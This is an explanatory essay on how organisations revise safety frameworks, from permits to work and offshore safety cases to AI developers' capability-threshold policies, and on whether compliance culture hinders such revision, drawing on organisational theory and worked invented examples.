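# How organisations adapt safety frameworks, and whether compliance culture prevents adaptation

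## What a safety framework is, and what it means to adapt one

A safety framework is a standing document that sets out how an organisation will assess a hazard, what protections each level of hazard requires, and who decides. Chemical plants and offshore oil platforms have long worked under such documents, and developers of advanced AI models have done so since 2023. When equipment ages, a model gains an ability nobody tested for, or a test turns out to measure the wrong thing, someone has to choose between following the document as it stands and changing it. A common worry is that a culture of compliance makes people choose badly, because they cling to the written rule, or satisfy it on paper and stop thinking about the hazard. This worry is hard to test, partly because "adapting" a framework can mean improving it or backing out of its commitments.

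### Two frameworks at work

The permit to work is one of the simplest safety frameworks. In *Why are permit to work systems important?*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, reserves the permit for jobs where ordinary instructions are not enough, such as welding, entering a vessel, or cutting into a pipe that carries something hazardous. A responsible person assesses the job and writes down what the crew will do, when, and which parts of the plant are safe. The crew sign to show that they understand the risks and precautions. The responsible person checks safety at each stage, and if the job runs past the end of the shift, the crew leave it in a safe state with clear instructions for the next one. When the job is finished, the crew formally hand the equipment back to the people who run the plant.

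An AI developer's framework has the same parts, spread over a whole company and a much less familiar hazard. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. It is concerned only with severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Biology shows how the parts fit together:

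- The capability threshold, meaning the level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger protections, is the point at which a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI calls this level "High".
- The evaluation is a set of automated tests that every covered model takes before release. They cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the idea to the release of the agent. Staff compile the results in a report to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, which can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for slower work such as laboratory studies and expert attacks on the model.
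- The safeguards are the protections that a model over the threshold needs, such as refusals that hold up under attack, monitoring for misuse, and security for the model's weights (the files that anyone would need in order to run a stolen copy). Staff write a second report on how the harm could come about, which safeguard blocks each route, how well it works and what risk remains.
- The decision belongs to OpenAI's leadership, which accepts or rejects the advisory group's recommendation. A committee of the board oversees those decisions.

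The level above "High" is "Critical", at which OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. This is version 2 of the framework, dated April 2025. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it.

Nobody can see whether a model has crossed the biology threshold just by looking at it, as a supervisor can see whether a fitter has isolated a pipe. OpenAI therefore treats test scores as indications and relies on "holistic judgment" to decide, so two honest people could apply the same text to the same model and disagree.

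Companies can also adapt some frameworks without revising the text. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" below the level of real danger. When a model reaches one, the company studies how close the danger is, and it may move the threshold if it judges the risk acceptable and the dangerous level still distant. OpenAI's framework lets it lower its own requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI judges the overall risk not meaningfully higher, says so publicly, and stays more protective than the other developer. Counting only published new versions will therefore miss some adaptations.

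### How AI developers came to write frameworks

Anthropic published the first of these policies on 19 September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the policy's most notable promise as a commitment to pause the scaling of models, or delay their deployment, whenever the company's ability to build them outstrips its ability to follow its own safety procedures. A week later METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, set out the general idea, on which it had been consulting with several parties. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) lists five things a developer should state: the capabilities beyond which it would be unsafe to continue, the protections it needs, how it will test, what it will do if the tests come out badly, and how outsiders can check. In one of METR's examples, if a model could increase the risk from bioweapons,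 strong security against theft must be in place before anyone builds it, and monitoring and restrictions must be in place before anyone deploys it. Such promises are now usually called if-then commitments, though METR's term was "responsible scaling policy".

The rule was attractive because people who disagreed about the danger could still agree on it. If the evaluations are accurate, development stops when dangerous capabilities appear and otherwise continues. METR conceded that this was a large "if", because the science of such evaluations was very new and the tests might miss early warnings or produce constant false alarms. METR therefore expected developers to revise their policies as they gained experience, and asked only that they not do so "in a rushed or opaque way".

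OpenAI followed with a beta version of its framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind (2024) published its first on 17 May 2024. Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed up to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a framework with thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them. The signatories also reserved the right to change their approaches as the science developed, provided they published the changes and their reasons.

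Four more companies have since joined. By December 2025 twelve developers had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) also count at least twelve in *International AI Safety Report*, and say that the number more than doubled during 2025. The count depends on what qualifies, since an earlier edition of the survey by METR (2025) mentions similar documents from IBM and Samsung, which are not among the twelve. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds and eight contain conditions for halting development, but all twelve provide for updating the framework itself.

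### Adopting, revising and enforcing

Adopting a framework means putting it into force, revising it means changing the text, and enforcing it means checking that people do what the text requires and acting when they don't. An organisation can do one of these well and another very badly, so evidence about one shows little about the others. For instance, the twelve published AI frameworks are evidence only of adoption.

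In British offshore oil and gas, an outside regulator controls major revisions to safety cases. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that an installation is safe enough for its stated use, and every operator must have one for its installation. Official guidance quoted in *Guidance on whether a change constitutes a material change*, published by the trade body OEUK, calls safety cases "living" documents, which operators should revise as necessary. But under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, a revision that makes a material change has no effect until the operator has sent the regulator a marked-up version, normally at least three months ahead, and the regulator has accepted it. If an operator classes a large change as a small one, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) can challenge the classification and direct a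 revision, according to its *Material change to a safety case*, guidance written under the earlier 2005 regulations. HSE's *Thorough Reviews* also requires operators to re-examine the whole safety case at least every five years, even if nothing has changed.

AI developers mostly revise their frameworks on their own authority, although laws in California and the European Union have begun to attach duties to these documents. Material change matters for AI frameworks too, where it means an edit that alters what a commitment covers, when it applies, whom it binds, how strongly it binds them, what the developer discloses, or what happens in response to a result. Google DeepMind reviews its framework at least once a year, and usefully separates whether the framework still suits the risks from whether the company has adhered to it.

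The split is useful because the remedies differ. HSE's *Permit to Work Systems* lists several ways permits contribute to major accidents, including using the wrong type of permit, not following its terms, and monitoring the system too little. It also describes a case in which an employee knowingly bypassed the permit system to help an operator. Nobody assessed a breathing line, and the operator inhaled nitrogen instead of air. A better-worded permit would not have protected him. OpenAI has an internal process for such failures. Any employee can report a suspected violation of the framework, and the company commits to investigating reports and correcting the violations it confirms.

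### Compliance culture

Compliance culture is a shared habit of judging safety work by whether people met the written requirement, rather than by whether the risk fell. This is different from obeying rules. A fitter who never starts a job without a permit is obeying a rule, and the nitrogen case is a good reason for him to do so. He shows compliance culture only if he stops thinking about whether the pipe is safe once the permit is signed. HSE addresses this habit in the first principle on its list for permit systems, which is that issuing a permit "does not, by itself, make a job safe".

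On most days, meeting the requirement also lowers the risk, so an observer cannot tell which of the two a supervisor cares about. The difference shows when a crew has met every requirement but the hazard is still there, or when a team has missed a requirement but lowered the risk another way. An observer can then see which of the two teams managers reprimand, whether anyone reports the mismatch upwards, and whether the report leads to a change in the rule, a change in the work, or another signature. The start of a shift is a promising time to look because, according to HSE's guidance, permits can pile up then faster than the people who authorise them can properly check the jobs.

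Safety culture is a broader term than compliance culture. It refers to the shared beliefs and habits that determine how seriously an organisation takes safety. An organisation can have both a strong safety culture and a compliance culture. For example, its managers may care a great deal about safety and spend freely on it, but judge the spending by the number of completed forms. A company that ignores both its rules and its hazards has a poor safety culture but little or no compliance culture, so a bad score on a general safety survey does not show that compliance culture caused the problem.

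An investigator who infers a compliance culture from an outdated rule cannot then use that culture to explain why the rule survived. The investigator needs independent evidence of the culture, such as interviews, minutes or observed decisions.

### Three claims in place of one

"Compliance culture prevents adaptation" runs together several claims that call for different evidence.

People may keep rules after the conditions they were written for have changed, which is rigidity in the strict sense. To test whether compliance culture causes this, a researcher has to date the change in conditions, measure how long the old rule stayed in use afterwards, and check whether it lasted longer where compliance culture was stronger. The comparison is needed because rules can also outlast their purpose when nobody notices the change or when approval takes months.

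Organisations may also keep rules for show while staff work differently, or follow rules that don't serve their purpose. Organisational researchers call the first problem policy-practice decoupling, and a visit to the workplace can expose it. They call the second means-ends decoupling. Only measuring the risk itself would reveal this second problem, because an audit would find that staff had followed the policy.

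The last claim is almost the opposite. Organisations may change their rules quite readily, but to suit what they already want to do. The evidence for this is the direction and timing of the changes, and whether the organisation acknowledges them. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares material changes in AI frameworks with the developers' own accounts of them, and shows that acknowledgement, at least, can be measured. If this claim is true, the usual advice to be less rigid about rules would make matters worse, and some stubborn attachment to the written rule would help protect against self-serving changes.

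These claims can all be true in one company, each for different rules. A rule that causes little trouble may stay for years, while a burdensome one gets rewritten in a month.

### An evaluation that is always late

Take an invented developer whose framework requires a test of its strongest model for dangerous biological knowledge every three months. Over a year the team finishes two of the four tests on time. The company then changes "three months" to "six months". (Anthropic has made a real change of this sort.)

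The edited sentence would be the same whether the change was learning or loosening. Perhaps a careful test takes four months, and the short interval was pushing the team into shallow ones. Or the company may have given the team too few people, and a late test was about to delay a product launch.

The missing facts include how fast the model is improving. Suppose the alert threshold sits 12 points below the dangerous score, and a model has just tested slightly under the alert. If scores rise by *r* points a month and the interval is *T* months, the next test comes in time only if *r* × *T* is no more than about 12. At one point a month, a six-month interval uses up half the margin and the edit is harmless. At three points a month, the model gains 9 points in three months, which is within the margin, but 18 in six, so it passes the dangerous score before the next test. Google DeepMind similarly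 says it may test more often, or adjust its alert thresholds, if the rate of progress makes its safety buffer inadequate. A developer that had checked its own rate of progress before choosing six months would have a record of doing so.

It also matters who proposed the edit, whether anyone outside the product team could have refused it, and whether a launch was pending. Other relevant facts are whether the company replaced the lost tests, for example with an extra test after any large jump in ability, and whether it published the change with the real reason. None of these is decisive alone, because a company can make a sound change at a convenient moment, and a published reason can be a pretext.

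Leaving the sentence unchanged would also have had consequences. If the team kept missing the deadline, the company's practice would differ from its written rule. If managers insisted on punctuality, the team might meet every deadline by rerunning an old test that no longer reveals much about new models, and the company would then know less than before.

If, after the edit, the team finishes thorough tests within six months, that supports the claim that three months was too short. If the team misses the six-month deadline too, it probably lacked staff or willingness, and the longer interval has only increased the time between tests.

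## Why organisations keep rules after conditions change

Organisational theorists have offered at least four explanations for why organisations keep following rules that no longer fit. Something like compliance culture is the cause in only one of them, goal displacement. The other three (structural inertia, competency traps and threat rigidity) could keep old rules in place even where everyone judged safety work by its effect on risk. Other theorists argue instead that formal rules and established routines can help an organisation change.

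### When following the rule becomes the goal

The sociologist Robert Merton first published his account of goal displacement in 1940. In *Social Theory and Social Structure*, Merton (1957) argues that a bureaucracy needs officials who behave predictably, so it instils a stronger sense of duty than the work strictly requires, much as an engineer designs a bridge to carry more than its expected load. This excess leads officials to transfer their devotion from the organisation's aims to the details of its rules, and following a rule becomes an end in itself. Officials then cannot adapt to cases that nobody foresaw when the rule was written, and the discipline that generally makes the office efficient makes it inefficient in those cases.

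Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. American officials refused him citizenship because he had not lived in the United States for five continuous years. He had spent part of that time with Byrd's expedition, on a ship under the American flag and at an Antarctic camp on land under an American claim. The case is less clear than Merton suggests. The naturalisation bureau explained that treating the camp as American soil would have meant ruling on an international question, which it had no authority to do. An official who cared about the purpose of the residence rule might have given the same answer.

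Merton traces officials' devotion to rules partly to pensions, secure tenure and promotion by seniority, all of which reward conformity. He also blames pride in their craft, which makes them resist changes that others impose. If he is right, goal displacement should be weaker in a young AI company, where few people expect a job for life, than in a civil service. But he illustrates the process without measuring it, and he does not compare strict offices with lax ones. He also thought that people attached to a rule seldom fully realise it has become inadequate, so a survey asking staff whether their rules are out of date could miss the problem.

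### Explanations that need no compliance culture

In 1984 the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that organisations keep old rules because of competition between organisations. On their account, organisations survive if they are reliable and accountable. The course text *Organizational Ecology* defines reliability as reasonable certainty about when a product will arrive and how good it will be, and accountability as the ability to document and reconstruct how the organisation reached its decisions. In Kelly and Amburgey's (1991) summary of the rest of the argument, standardised routines and institutionalisation (roughly, people coming to take the structure for granted) make an organisation's structure reproducible from one day to the next. This makes the organisation inert, so it attempts fewer changes to its core features, and the changes it does attempt raise its risk of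 failure.

Selection of this kind can make an industry more rigid even if no individual company changes. *The evolution of inertia* (Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll, 2004) proves within a formal theory that the median level of inertia rises over time in a population that no new organisations enter. Imagine five firms that score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for resistance to reorganisation. The median is 3. If the two firms with the lowest scores close, the median rises to 4, although the remaining firms' scores are the same as before.

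The theorem fits AI frameworks imperfectly. It assumes a closed population, but new AI companies keep arriving. It also concerns an organisation's architecture, such as which unit answers to which. Moving the final decision on a dangerous model from the executives to the board would be an architectural change, but extending a period in a framework from three months to six would not.

Hannan and colleagues also find that selection favours inertia more strongly when an organisation is intricate and when its members cannot easily see how its parts fit together. A related working paper, *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited III*, contains a similar theorem about limited foresight. Both results give organisations a reason for caution other than attachment to rules. If a company can't tell what else a rule change will affect, keeping the rule as it is may be the better choice.

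A competency trap arises within a single organisation when its skill at an inferior routine keeps it from adopting a better one. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, describe organisations as storing the lessons of experience in routines, which outlast the people who learned them. An organisation learns which routines to use while getting better at the ones it uses. If an inferior routine does well enough early on, staff practise it and improve, and they never practise the better routine enough to make it worth using.

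Levitt and March report a learning curve from aircraft manufacture that can be used to estimate how much practice favours an old procedure over a better new one. The labour cost of the *n*th airframe was roughly *C*₁ × *n*⁻ᵃ, where *C*₁ is the cost of the first airframe and *a* is a constant. If an evaluation team's hours follow the same curve with *a* = 0.3, an old test that took 100 hours the first time takes about 25 on the hundredth run. A better test that takes 60 hours on its first run does not drop below 25 until the nineteenth. A manager comparing timesheets would probably abandon the better test well before then.

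The new test would overtake the old one on its second run if its first run took only 30 hours, or on its sixth if the team learned it faster, with *a* = 0.5. This fits Levitt and March's general claim that people are less likely to stay with an inferior routine when the new one is much better or when they learn it quickly.

The hours a safety test takes are a poor measure of its value, but the team sees them every time and rarely sees the test catch a danger. If a bad rule carries a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident each year, an organisation that follows it still has about a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without one. People then tend to credit the routine they happened to use, even though almost any routine would have looked successful. Levitt and March call this superstitious learning.

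Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, argue that danger reinforces habits. Under threat, people attend to fewer sources of information, control passes to fewer and more senior people, and the organisation falls back on its best-learned response. They based the argument on earlier studies of individuals under stress, of groups, and of organisations in crisis, and collected no new data.

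In Staw and colleagues' threat-rigidity theory, a threat makes a group more rigid only under some conditions. A group that blames an outside source and expects to prevail becomes more united and plays down dissent. If it blames its own failings or expects to lose, its leaders tend to lose control and dissent comes into the open. A developer might therefore become more rigid after an attack by outsiders and less rigid after a mistake of its own. Staw and colleagues also accept that a familiar response may be exactly right when conditions change gradually, but it does harm when the change is radical and past lessons no longer apply.

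The theory has been popular, but it is less well developed than its popularity suggests. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed four decades of work and found that researchers had often strayed from the theory's assumptions. It lists as open questions which kinds of threat produce rigid responses and in what circumstances.

"Rigidity" can also refer to two different failures, which Clark Gilbert separated in a 2005 study of newspapers facing the internet. An organisation with rigid resources doesn't move its money, while one with rigid routines may move the money but keeps working in the old way. Gilbert found that a sense of threat made newspapers more willing to spend but less willing to change their routines, so they paid for websites and then ran them much like printed papers. By analogy, a developer frightened by an incident might double its safety staff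 but have all of them run the old tests.

### Rules and routines that help people change

Adler and Borys (1996), in *Two Types of Bureaucracy*, argue that researchers had measured how many rules a workplace has but neglected what kind they are. Enabling rules help people master their tasks, while coercive rules extract effort and compliance from them. Lumping the two together could explain why findings on the effects of rules conflict. One study they review, of an electronics firm and a radio station, found that more written rules were associated with more stress and less innovation. But a 1991 meta-analysis by Damanpour found that formal rules were mostly associated with more innovation in manufacturing and profit-making organisations, and with less in most studies of service and non-profit ones.

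Adler and Borys took their idea of an enabling rule from research on equipment design and gave it four features. Repair means the people doing the work can fix the procedure when it breaks down. Internal transparency means they can see how the procedure works and the reasons for it. Global transparency means they can see how their part fits into the whole process. Flexibility means they can depart from the procedure when the job requires it.

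An instruction to test every six months doesn't show the reasoning behind the interval. Adding "assumes gains of less than two points a month" lets any engineer see when the instruction has expired.

The studies that Adler and Borys review mostly measured attitudes such as satisfaction and stress, and some measured innovation. Neither is the same as updating a safety rule when the hazard changes. Flexibility is also risky in hazardous work, because a fitter who is allowed to depart from a procedure for a good reason may also do so for a bad one.

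In *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change* (2003), Feldman and Pentland focus more on what people do with a routine than on how anyone designs it. They distinguish its ostensive aspect, roughly the general pattern, from its performative aspect, the actions of particular people at a particular time and place. People use the pattern to guide what they do, and what they do can alter the pattern. Suppose a supervisor starts walking along the pipe before he signs a permit. His colleagues copy him, and after a year everyone thinks of the walk as part of issuing a permit, though nobody has changed the written procedure.

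The same process could lead a crew to skip the isolation check, so the theory explains why practice gets worse as easily as why it improves. It is still a useful warning to anyone comparing published versions of a framework, because unchanged text is weak evidence that practice has stayed the same.

Argyris and Schon, in *What Is An Organization That It May Learn?*, distinguish two kinds of learning by how deep the change goes. In single-loop learning, people correct an error by changing their methods but not their values or norms. In double-loop learning, they change the norms that made it an error. Argyris and Schon borrow the distinction from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby, who used a thermostat as one of his examples. Opening an air valve to hold the temperature at its setting is like single-loop learning, and changing the setting is like double-loop learning.

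Their example is a chemical company that sets up a research division in order to grow. The division develops technologies that the company could exploit only by selling consumer products, which it has never done. This conflicts with the managers' desire for predictable operations, and the conflict gets worse as the division performs better. If one faction overpowers the other, the company settles the dispute without learning anything. If the managers ask why they want that much growth, or that kind of predictability, they may adopt different norms.

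Double-loop learning does not necessarily improve an organisation's norms. Argyris and Schon say that one can judge the new norms only by examining the changes themselves and the inquiry that produced them. A developer that thinks hard about how much risk to accept, and decides to accept more, has learned in their sense.

### Does reliability require inertia?

Hannan and Freeman argue that because staff must do the same thing every time, the organisation must resist changing what they do. This inference is doubtful. A crew is reliable if every shift follows the current permit procedure. The company is accountable if an investigator can later find out which version applied, who approved it and why. Both are possible when the procedure changes from year to year, as long as nobody rewrites it on the spot. Rules about revision can prevent such improvised changes, as they do for British offshore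 safety cases.

Frequent revision still has drawbacks. While staff learn a new version, two shifts may follow different ones, and an edit may disrupt parts of the system that nobody considered when drafting it. Approval also takes time. The need for reliability therefore limits how fast an organisation can safely change its rules, but this is a much weaker constraint than inertia. Organisations can ease it by writing rules that provide for some adjustments, as Google DeepMind does with the frequency of its tests.

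Threat-rigidity theory predicts that people in an emergency will fall back on habit just when they need a new response. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009), a conference paper, argues that two existing practices can reduce this tendency. One is the set of principles that researchers have drawn from high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations with few accidents. The other is crew resource management, which trains aircrew to share information and question the captain. Both practices require considerable discipline, so if they work as claimed, discipline and flexibility are compatible. However, they concern how crews behave in a crisis, and a company that handles crises well could still be slow to revise its written rules.

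### A hazard that outgrows its review

The invented developer from the earlier example has an alert threshold 12 points below the dangerous score. It chose to test every six months when its models were gaining one point a month. Its latest model has just tested slightly under the alert threshold, and a new training method now adds three points a month. At that rate, the model will reach the dangerous score in about four months, two months before the next test and five months before the annual review of the framework.

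To avoid being late, the company must notice the faster growth, approve a shorter interval and run the test within those four months. If approval takes three, one month remains for everything else. At the old rate of growth it would have had twelve months, which would have been ample. Hannan and Freeman defined inertia by comparing how fast an organisation can reorganise with how fast its surroundings change. The company has become inert by this definition, even though it works as quickly as before.

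| Explanation | What happens in the four months | What would get the interval changed |
|---|---|---|
| Goal displacement, from Merton | The team prepares for a punctual test at six months and regards that as doing its job | A question from someone with no attachment to the rule |
| Structural inertia, from Hannan and Freeman | The company keeps to a process that it can document and repeat | Possibly nothing, with more adaptable rivals taking its place if its slowness proves costly |
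| Threat rigidity, from Staw and colleagues | If people see the growth as an outside threat, senior staff take over and order the most familiar test | Blame falling on the company itself, which lets dissent out |
| Competency trap, from Levitt and March | The team stays with the slow, thorough test that it runs well, and nobody develops a quick one | A much better quick test, or one that is easy to learn |
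| Enabling rules, from Adler and Borys | Engineers see that the assumption behind six months has failed, and say so | The engineers' own power to repair the rule |
| Changing routines, from Feldman and Pentland | Some engineers start running early checks, and others copy them | Early checks becoming normal, with the text catching up later or never |
| Double-loop learning, from Argyris and Schon | Managers may shorten the interval, which is single-loop, or ask whether to train models this fast at all | An inquiry into what the company is trying to achieve |

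Four of these explanations can end in the same missed date, so the missed date is poor evidence for any one of them.

### What would count for and against rigidity

The evidence of rigidity would be strong if people at the company knew that growth had sped up, had a workable shorter interval available, and kept the old one anyway. It would be stronger still if the old rule was a nuisance to them. Testing twice a year is cheaper than testing every month, so a company that cared mainly about cost would also keep this interval. Saving money would not explain why a company kept paying for a test that everyone knew was useless.

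More evidence is needed to show that compliance culture is the cause. If Merton's mechanism is at work, newcomers and outsiders would notice that the test interval is outdated before veterans do. Managers would praise punctual tests without asking about the margin, and would reprimand an engineer who tested early for departing from the schedule. If the cause were a competency trap, the old test would last longest where staff had practised it most, whatever their managers praised, and staff would drop it soon after someone produced a much better one. If the cause were structural inertia, companies that reorganised their core features would fail more often than similar companies that did not.

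Other findings would count against rigidity altogether. Nobody on the testing team may have heard about the new training method, which would point to a communication problem. An amendment may already have been waiting for approval, or engineers may have been running monthly checks that the written rule did not yet mention. The company might also have considered a shorter interval and rejected it because it had evidence that the faster growth was temporary. Rigidity would be hardest to defend as an explanation if the company left this interval alone for a year but took only three weeks that same year to rewrite a rule that was holding up a launch.

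## Why organisations adopt rules for show

People often don't follow the rules their organisation keeps, although most explanations of rigidity assume they do. A company can leave an outdated rule in its manual for years because nobody works by it, so keeping it causes almost no trouble. Since the 1970s sociologists have asked why organisations write such rules in the first place. Their answers matter to anyone trying to infer a company's intentions from its published revisions.

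### Rules as credentials

Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt departments, policies and programmes partly to look legitimate. The usual view had been that organisations adopt them because they help to coordinate complicated work. People come to regard certain structures as the mark of a responsible organisation, and an organisation that lacks them finds it harder to borrow money, attract support or answer a charge of negligence. Meyer and Rowan call these shared beliefs "myths". A myth in this sense may be true, but people accept it without checking whether the structures improve the work.

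In one of their examples, organisations set up safety programmes and brought in safety professionals as safety became an issue in law, in unions and in public opinion. Accountants value a safety department at what such departments are worth in the outside world, whether or not it contributes anything measurable.

General rules can fit particular jobs badly, and a manager who enforced them to the letter would create a public record of the poor fit. Meyer and Rowan consider several ways out. The organisation could refuse the rules, but it would lose the support that comes with them. It could admit that the rules don't suit its work, but that would discredit it. It could promise reform, but that would imply that its present structure is inadequate.

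On this account, organisations instead leave the formal structure in place and let the work vary. Managers delegate to professionals, keep goals vague, and avoid figures on results. Hospitals, for example, try to ignore information about how many patients they cure. An inspector could upset this arrangement, so organisations keep inspections rare or turn them into formalities. The inspectors often go along with this. Accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government departments accept credentials at face value because this gives them more stability and certainty than checking would.

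Organisations can adopt rules for show without anyone being cynical. Everyone assumes that everyone else is doing their job, and committed staff keep things running behind the scenes, sometimes by breaking the formal rules. Meyer and Rowan call the resulting confidence "in no way fraudulent", but take no position on whether such organisations serve society well.

The theory fits best where outsiders can't judge the product. Customers can inspect a car, but it is much harder to show that a school has educated someone poorly. Meyer and Rowan count research and development units among the organisations whose output is hard to appraise. Safety is an extreme case because its product is the absence of accidents, so AI developers' frameworks could plausibly be ceremonial. But Meyer and Rowan illustrated their theory without testing it. They proposed experiments, such as testing whether banks would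 lend more to a firm that attached econometric projections to its plans.

### Why companies end up with similar rules

Organisations in the same industry tend to adopt the same structures, a tendency sociologists call isomorphism. DiMaggio and Powell (1983) argue that this can happen even though each is only trying to deal rationally with uncertainty and constraint. They describe three pressures towards it: coercion by governments and others on whom the organisation depends, imitation of others when nobody knows what works, and professional norms that staff carry from one employer to the next.

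All three could have shaped AI frameworks. Governments obtained public promises from sixteen companies in Seoul, later adopters had earlier frameworks to copy, and safety researchers who change jobs may take their methods with them. Yet similarity is weak evidence that the frameworks are for show. Two developers worried about the same biological threat may sensibly write the same threshold, just as two oil platforms with the same fire hazard need much the same precautions. Stronger evidence would be a company copying a rule that it had no staff to carry out.

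### Two gaps between a rule and its purpose

Meyer and Rowan were mainly concerned with policy-practice decoupling, in which organisations adopt rules but don't follow them. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) argue that this familiar gap has hidden a more common and more consequential one, means-ends decoupling, in which organisations follow rules that have no clear link to the intended results.

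A permit to work can fail in two ways. A crew may sign the form without isolating the pipe, so their practice doesn't match the policy. Or they may comply fully, completing every check on the form, and still be in danger because the form leaves out the one line that carries nitrogen.

Bromley and Powell argue that as demands for accountability and transparency grow, outsiders press organisations to follow their own policies in more and more areas, which makes it harder simply to ignore a policy. But where nobody can tell which activities achieve the goal, monitoring can only establish that the activities took place. Bromley and Powell expect internal structures to grow more complex, organisations to be in "a state of perpetual reform", and monitoring often to draw resources away from the core goals.

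Their article reviews and criticises earlier research, and the trend it describes can be read more optimistically. People can discover and fix a gap between a test and its purpose only once a team runs the test faithfully. Some of the apparent rise in means-ends decoupling may therefore be old failures that people have only now discovered. Someone has to measure results to tell these from new failures. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling*, a 2024 article on corporate social responsibility, urges researchers to study how companies' programmes affect the environment and society, not only whether companies carry them out.

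### Strict rules where results are hard to see

Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, argues that monitoring can widen the gap between means and ends, which would make it harmful as well as wasteful. In an opaque field, observers struggle to see what organisations do, to connect it with results, and to measure those results. Wijen's cases are voluntary sustainability standards such as Fairtrade, whose labels give shoppers information that they can't get by looking at a product such as a banana.

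Opacity makes it easy for producers to adopt a label without doing the work it stands for. It also leaves honest producers unsure what to do, because the causes are hard to untangle and other producers' practices vary. Standard-setters naturally respond by writing concrete, uniform rules, attaching strong rewards and penalties, and teaching everyone the same "best practices". Wijen expects these measures to get producers to comply.

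The same measures can defeat the goal, for three reasons:

- A uniform rule deals with one cause and ignores its connections with others. Many standards ban child labour outright, but small farmers told critics of Fairtrade that enforcing the ban could reduce a family's income, and with it the children's chances of going to school.
- Places differ and conditions change. Fish migrate, so a fixed quota for a stock can do harm.
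- Strict rules discourage or forbid better methods that the standard-setter didn't think of.

The dilemma is that loosening the rules to allow for all this lets the shirkers back in.

A small calculation shows when strictness pays. Imagine a regulator choosing how AI developers should test for dangerous biological knowledge. If the regulator prescribes a single test, every developer runs it, and it catches a dangerous model with probability *s*. If developers design their own tests, a conscientious share *h* of them build good ones that catch a dangerous model with probability *g*, and the rest build token ones that catch it with probability *b*. The developers' own tests catch more on average when

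*h* × *g* + (1 − *h*) × *b* > *s*, which means *h* > (*s* − *b*) / (*g* − *b*).

With *s* at 40 per cent, *g* at 80 and *b* at 10, freedom is better only if more than about 43 per cent of developers are conscientious. If models then change, nobody updates the prescribed test and it catches only 20 per cent, the required share drops to about 14 per cent. A strict rule therefore gets worse with age even if everyone still obeys it. The calculation assumes that careless and conscientious developers are equally likely to build a dangerous model. If careless developers are more likely to, the case for strictness is stronger.

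Wijen thinks standard-setters can reduce the trade-off but not remove it. They can trace a rule's side effects before imposing it, and they can select and train members who share the goal and so need fewer rules. They can also apply a few principles to everyone and adapt the other rules to different settings, as the farming standard GlobalGAP does. Training is the least reassuring of these remedies, because an outsider can't easily see whether a company really shares the goal, and Wijen himself calls it naive to expect purely self-interested members to come to share it.

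The argument is conceptual, and the studies of sustainability standards that Wijen cites variously found good, modest, negative or no effects. The trade-off should shrink where results are easy to see. In athletics, for instance, strict drug tests need not undermine fair play. A developer that could directly measure how much its safeguards reduce misuse would have less need to choose between a strict rule and a useful one.

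### Auditors and judges

Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, made a related argument in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). Auditors often can't observe whether the work is good, so they check that the organisation has a system for controlling the work and that the system leaves records. Organisations then reshape their work to make it auditable, and a clean audit reassures the public whether or not anything has improved. Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, summarises a similar argument from Power's later book on risk management. Extra procedures multiply the categories in which an organisation documents its risks without necessarily reducing the uncertainty, and people come to care more about whether they can defend a decision than about the risk itself.

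Power describes something close to compliance culture, but his account suggests that staff learn it from whoever checks on them, rather than from the secure careers and pride in the craft that Merton blamed. A young company with no job security could therefore acquire it within a few audits. If so, compliance culture should be stronger where auditors read records than where they examine results.

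American civil-rights law prohibited discrimination at work but left vague what employers had to do about it. Employers responded with anti-discrimination policies, special offices and grievance procedures, which personnel professionals recommended to other firms. Lauren Edelman, an American scholar of law and organisations, found that judges increasingly accepted these structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. The firms had in effect helped to decide what the law required of them, which Edelman called the endogeneity of law.

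Meyer and Rowan had already pointed out that courts' ideas of negligence and prudence push organisations towards approved structures. Edelman's work adds that organisations also influence courts. If judges decide what a careful AI developer would have done from what developers generally write in their frameworks, the industry's habits could become its legal standard. This is an extrapolation, because Edelman's evidence comes from decades of employment cases, whereas AI frameworks date only from 2023.

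### When ceremony becomes practice

An organisation may come to follow a rule it first adopted for show. András Tilcsik (2010) studied a government agency in a post-communist country whose leaders had adopted a policy on paper but avoided it in practice because it conflicted with their beliefs. As the agency's staff changed, its practice came to match the policy, a process researchers call recoupling.

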